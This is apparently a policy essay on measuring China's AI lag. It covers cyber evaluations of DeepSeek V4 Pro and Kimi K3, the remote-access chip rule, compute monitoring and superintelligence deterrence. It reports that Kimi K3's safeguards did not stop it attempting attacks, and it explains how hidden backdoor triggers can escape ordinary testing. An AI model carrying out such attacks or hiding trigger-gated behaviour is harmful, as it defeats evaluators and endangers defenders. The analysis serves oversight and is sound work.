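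CAISI also gave each model the same token budget, which favours expensive models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a cyber range at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could make one attempt with Opus or about 70 with V4 Pro, and some of those 70 might succeed where a single attempt would fail.

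A lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. Suppose American models gain 50 points a month and the best Chinese model is 400 points, or eight months, behind. If the American pace doubles and the Chinese model stays 400 points behind, the lag soon falls to four months. This may explain part of the narrowing that AISI found in 2026. A shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare, whatever its cause.

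Politics is another reason to be suspicious of CAISI's findings. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, called the first evaluation proof that "American AI dominates". But AISI, which has no such point to prove, also found V4 Pro well behind. On short cyber tasks, V4 Pro matched an American model released five months earlier. On AISI's best-known cyber range, it did worse than an American model that was released seven months earlier and had not been a leader in cyber ability.

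### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought K3 could narrow the gap with American models to weeks.

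The two governments' institutes tested K3 together and published their results on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it well behind the leading American models:

| | Kimi K3 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through The Last Ones (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
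| Full takeovers of that network | 1 of 10 | Not given | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Software flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, averaged 16 steps on the same range. By that comparison, K3 was about five months behind. The estimate is rough because Moonshot's hosting setup allowed only a few tests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

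This was fast work, finished a week after the release and four days before anyone could download the weights. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking had taken 36 days. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Even a test on the first day would only let Washington or London warn defenders, not delay the release of the weights or ask for better safeguards.

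### What a released model cannot show

CAISI's estimate of China's lag compares the best models that each country has released. To estimate the lag between their best internal models, analysts would need to add the time American companies hold a model back before release and subtract the time Chinese companies do. With hypothetical delays of four months and one month, respectively, an eight-month lag becomes eleven months. If a Chinese company instead held its best model back for a year, the internal lag could be zero while CAISI still reported eight months.

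Chinese companies may also stop releasing the weights of their best models if they want to charge for those models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, calls open-weight release a strategy to make other countries dependent and says the money-making phase of that strategy has begun.

The House report also warns that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model could work normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. If the trigger were a string of eight letters and digits, there would be about 2.8 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a day would need over 7,000 years to try them all. Having the weights helps researchers look for a trigger in other ways, but passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

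Nor would testing V4 Pro show how much of DeepSeek's own research the model does.

### Chips, power and satellites

A large training run needs a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide. The number of operations in a run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed used, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about three times the level at which California's law begins to apply.

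Counting a developer's chips therefore gives a ceiling on the models it could train, but only if the records are complete. If smugglers had brought in another 50,000 chips, the estimate would be a third too low, and American exporters' records don't include Chinese-made chips. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may also have obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. This gap appeared after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier licensing scheme. A year later BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued guidance that sales to such subsidiaries still needed a licence. In the meantime, the government had no licence applications for sales where the seller thought no licence was necessary, so only the seller had a record of them.

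Legal chip sales are easier to follow. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume of that chip sold for use in the United States. It also requires buyers to screen remote users.

Analysts can check the chip count against a site's electricity use. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the large buildings, substation and cooling equipment of a site that size, and infrared sensors can detect its heat. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) urge US intelligence agencies to use such methods to find out where foreign competitors have computing power and what they do with it. They compare this to tracking the material for nuclear weapons.

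The comparison works better for finding data centres than for working out what they are used for, because a data centre has many harmless uses. Fist and colleagues explain that training tends to use more power and produces large coordinated peaks, while running a finished model can use less power, and use it more evenly. Seeing these patterns clearly requires a meter at the site, which a Chinese company would have to allow. Nobody yet knows whether the method would work against an operator who disguised them.

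Automated AI research is even harder to detect from outside, because AI agents designing a company's next model use the same chips and give off the same heat as an equal number writing code for its customers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer can rent time on chips in another country instead of owning them or bringing them into China. On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule against this. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports.

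"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule covers rentals far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time.

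BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading restrictions on shipping chips. It could also give the government a good deal of information. Data centres now have to investigate who their customers are, including indirect owners, so one that rents to an unfamiliar firm in Singapore has to find out whether the firm has a Chinese parent company. The government could then learn from licence applications who wants computing power, how much and where. A sudden rise in one developer's requests would be a reasonable sign of a large training run.

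Some rentals would fall outside the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. A developer could therefore avoid it by renting 700 chips at each of 20 unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could be enough for AI agents working on separate research tasks. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, and a customer could falsely claim that purpose.

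The two uses of the rule conflict. Refusing an application denies a developer computing power, but it also encourages the developer to move its work to data centres inside China, where no American supplier has to ask questions. If BIS refused nearly every application, it would soon receive few of them and learn little.

### Papers, job advertisements and spies

Chinese developers publish research papers and technical reports, which sometimes describe a training method in detail. They choose what to include, but analysts can also learn something when a developer unexpectedly stops publishing on a subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a company that usually publishes its methods for automating research stopped doing so, intelligence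 analysts should try to find out why, though the company might only be protecting a product.

According to the House report, much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, for instance by training on their answers. American AI companies can see some of the requests that Chinese developers send to get those answers, which may show what a developer is trying to improve. The companies would lose this evidence if the developer no longer needed American models.

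| Source | Large training run | AI doing the research | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The most computing power a developer could use | Almost nothing | Smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Rented computing abroad | Who rents, how much and when | Heavy use that customers don't explain | Tenants behind shell companies; small scattered rentals |
| Power and satellite images | Location, size and date of new sites | Almost nothing | Who uses the site and for what |
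| Research papers | Methods and sometimes the size of a run | Published tools and experiments | Whatever the company keeps secret |
| Hiring | Plans for larger systems | Rising output without new staff | The reason for a change in hiring |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Plans, dates and results | How much work managers leave to AI | Whatever the sources don't know |

Only the last source, spying, is likely to show directly how far a Chinese company has automated its research, and even that evidence may be unclear. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's research had sped up. An estimate based on a few stolen messages would probably be less precise.

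The public can't know what American agencies have already collected, and the House report has a classified annex. In their public *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, the agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement concerns China's ambition and wouldn't help an official decide whether a particular company was close to automating its research.

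The recommendations by Fist and colleagues suggest where the gaps are. They want the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to devote intelligence collection to Chinese regulators, company executives, leading researchers, computer systems and chip firms. The agencies would work in one place under common leadership, and all their analysts of Chinese technology would see the raw intelligence. Outside AI specialists would help interpret it. One aim would be to warn senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk.

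Sharing the raw material would help avoid repeating the NSA's failure before September 2001. Technical help matters as much, because without it an analyst who reads an intercepted remark about a new training method may not be able to tell whether the method is important.

### Deterrence that depends on detection

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, base a theory of deterrence on this kind of intelligence. They call the theory mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that alone built AI far beyond human ability might dominate every other state, or lose control of the AI and endanger them all, so its rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb the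 data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that because each state knows this, none makes an open bid for dominance.

The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but the timing differs. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack it failed to foresee, provided enough of its weapons survive. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so the threat of it deters only if the state can detect the project in time.

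Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm and sabotaging the rival would do it 10, including the risk of war. Sabotage is then worthwhile once the state thinks the rival is more than 10% likely to succeed. With poor intelligence, its estimate might stay at 5% until it is too late, or a false alarm might push the estimate to 20% and lead the state to attack an ordinary commercial project. That attack could start a war, whereas most false alarms in the earlier cases would only have taken up a reviewer's time.

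Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not see the dangerous moment coming. Chips and power stations are visible, but better algorithms need not be. If, for illustration, algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 140 megawatts today would need about 47 next year and 16 the year after. A satellite analyst watching for 140-megawatt sites would miss those later runs. An algorithm that greatly sped up automated research might need no new building.

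*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying on espionage, which can uncover plans and results that satellites can't. It also recommends that states share more information with one another, and suggests AI-assisted inspections that could confirm what a project is doing without revealing its secrets. Espionage could plausibly work against a large company, where hundreds of people may know that something has changed. It is less likely to catch a discovery that a few researchers make and put to use within weeks. The inspections are some way off. According to Fist and colleagues, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for verifying how someone else uses AI chips, and that is an optimistic count.

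The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 shocked investors. It showed that a Chinese company could get close to the American leaders with less computing power than many had thought necessary. But DeepSeek had released a preview of the model two months earlier, so part of the surprise came from people not paying attention.

Deterrence also requires China to see what American companies are doing. The best American models are closed, so Chinese testers can't download them the way CAISI downloads DeepSeek's, but they can read what Anthropic and METR have published about Anthropic's progress. No Chinese developer is known to have let outsiders make an assessment like METR's.

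Chinese leaders have said publicly that they worry about being shut out. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. By September 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both voicing concern about AI's risks while continuing to race, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). They also have an official dialogue on AI, which Fist and colleagues want the United States to use to agree on guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways to check compliance. If the guidelines set out in advance which kinds of project each side would regard as dangerous, a mistaken attack would be less likely even before either side could inspect the other's data centres.
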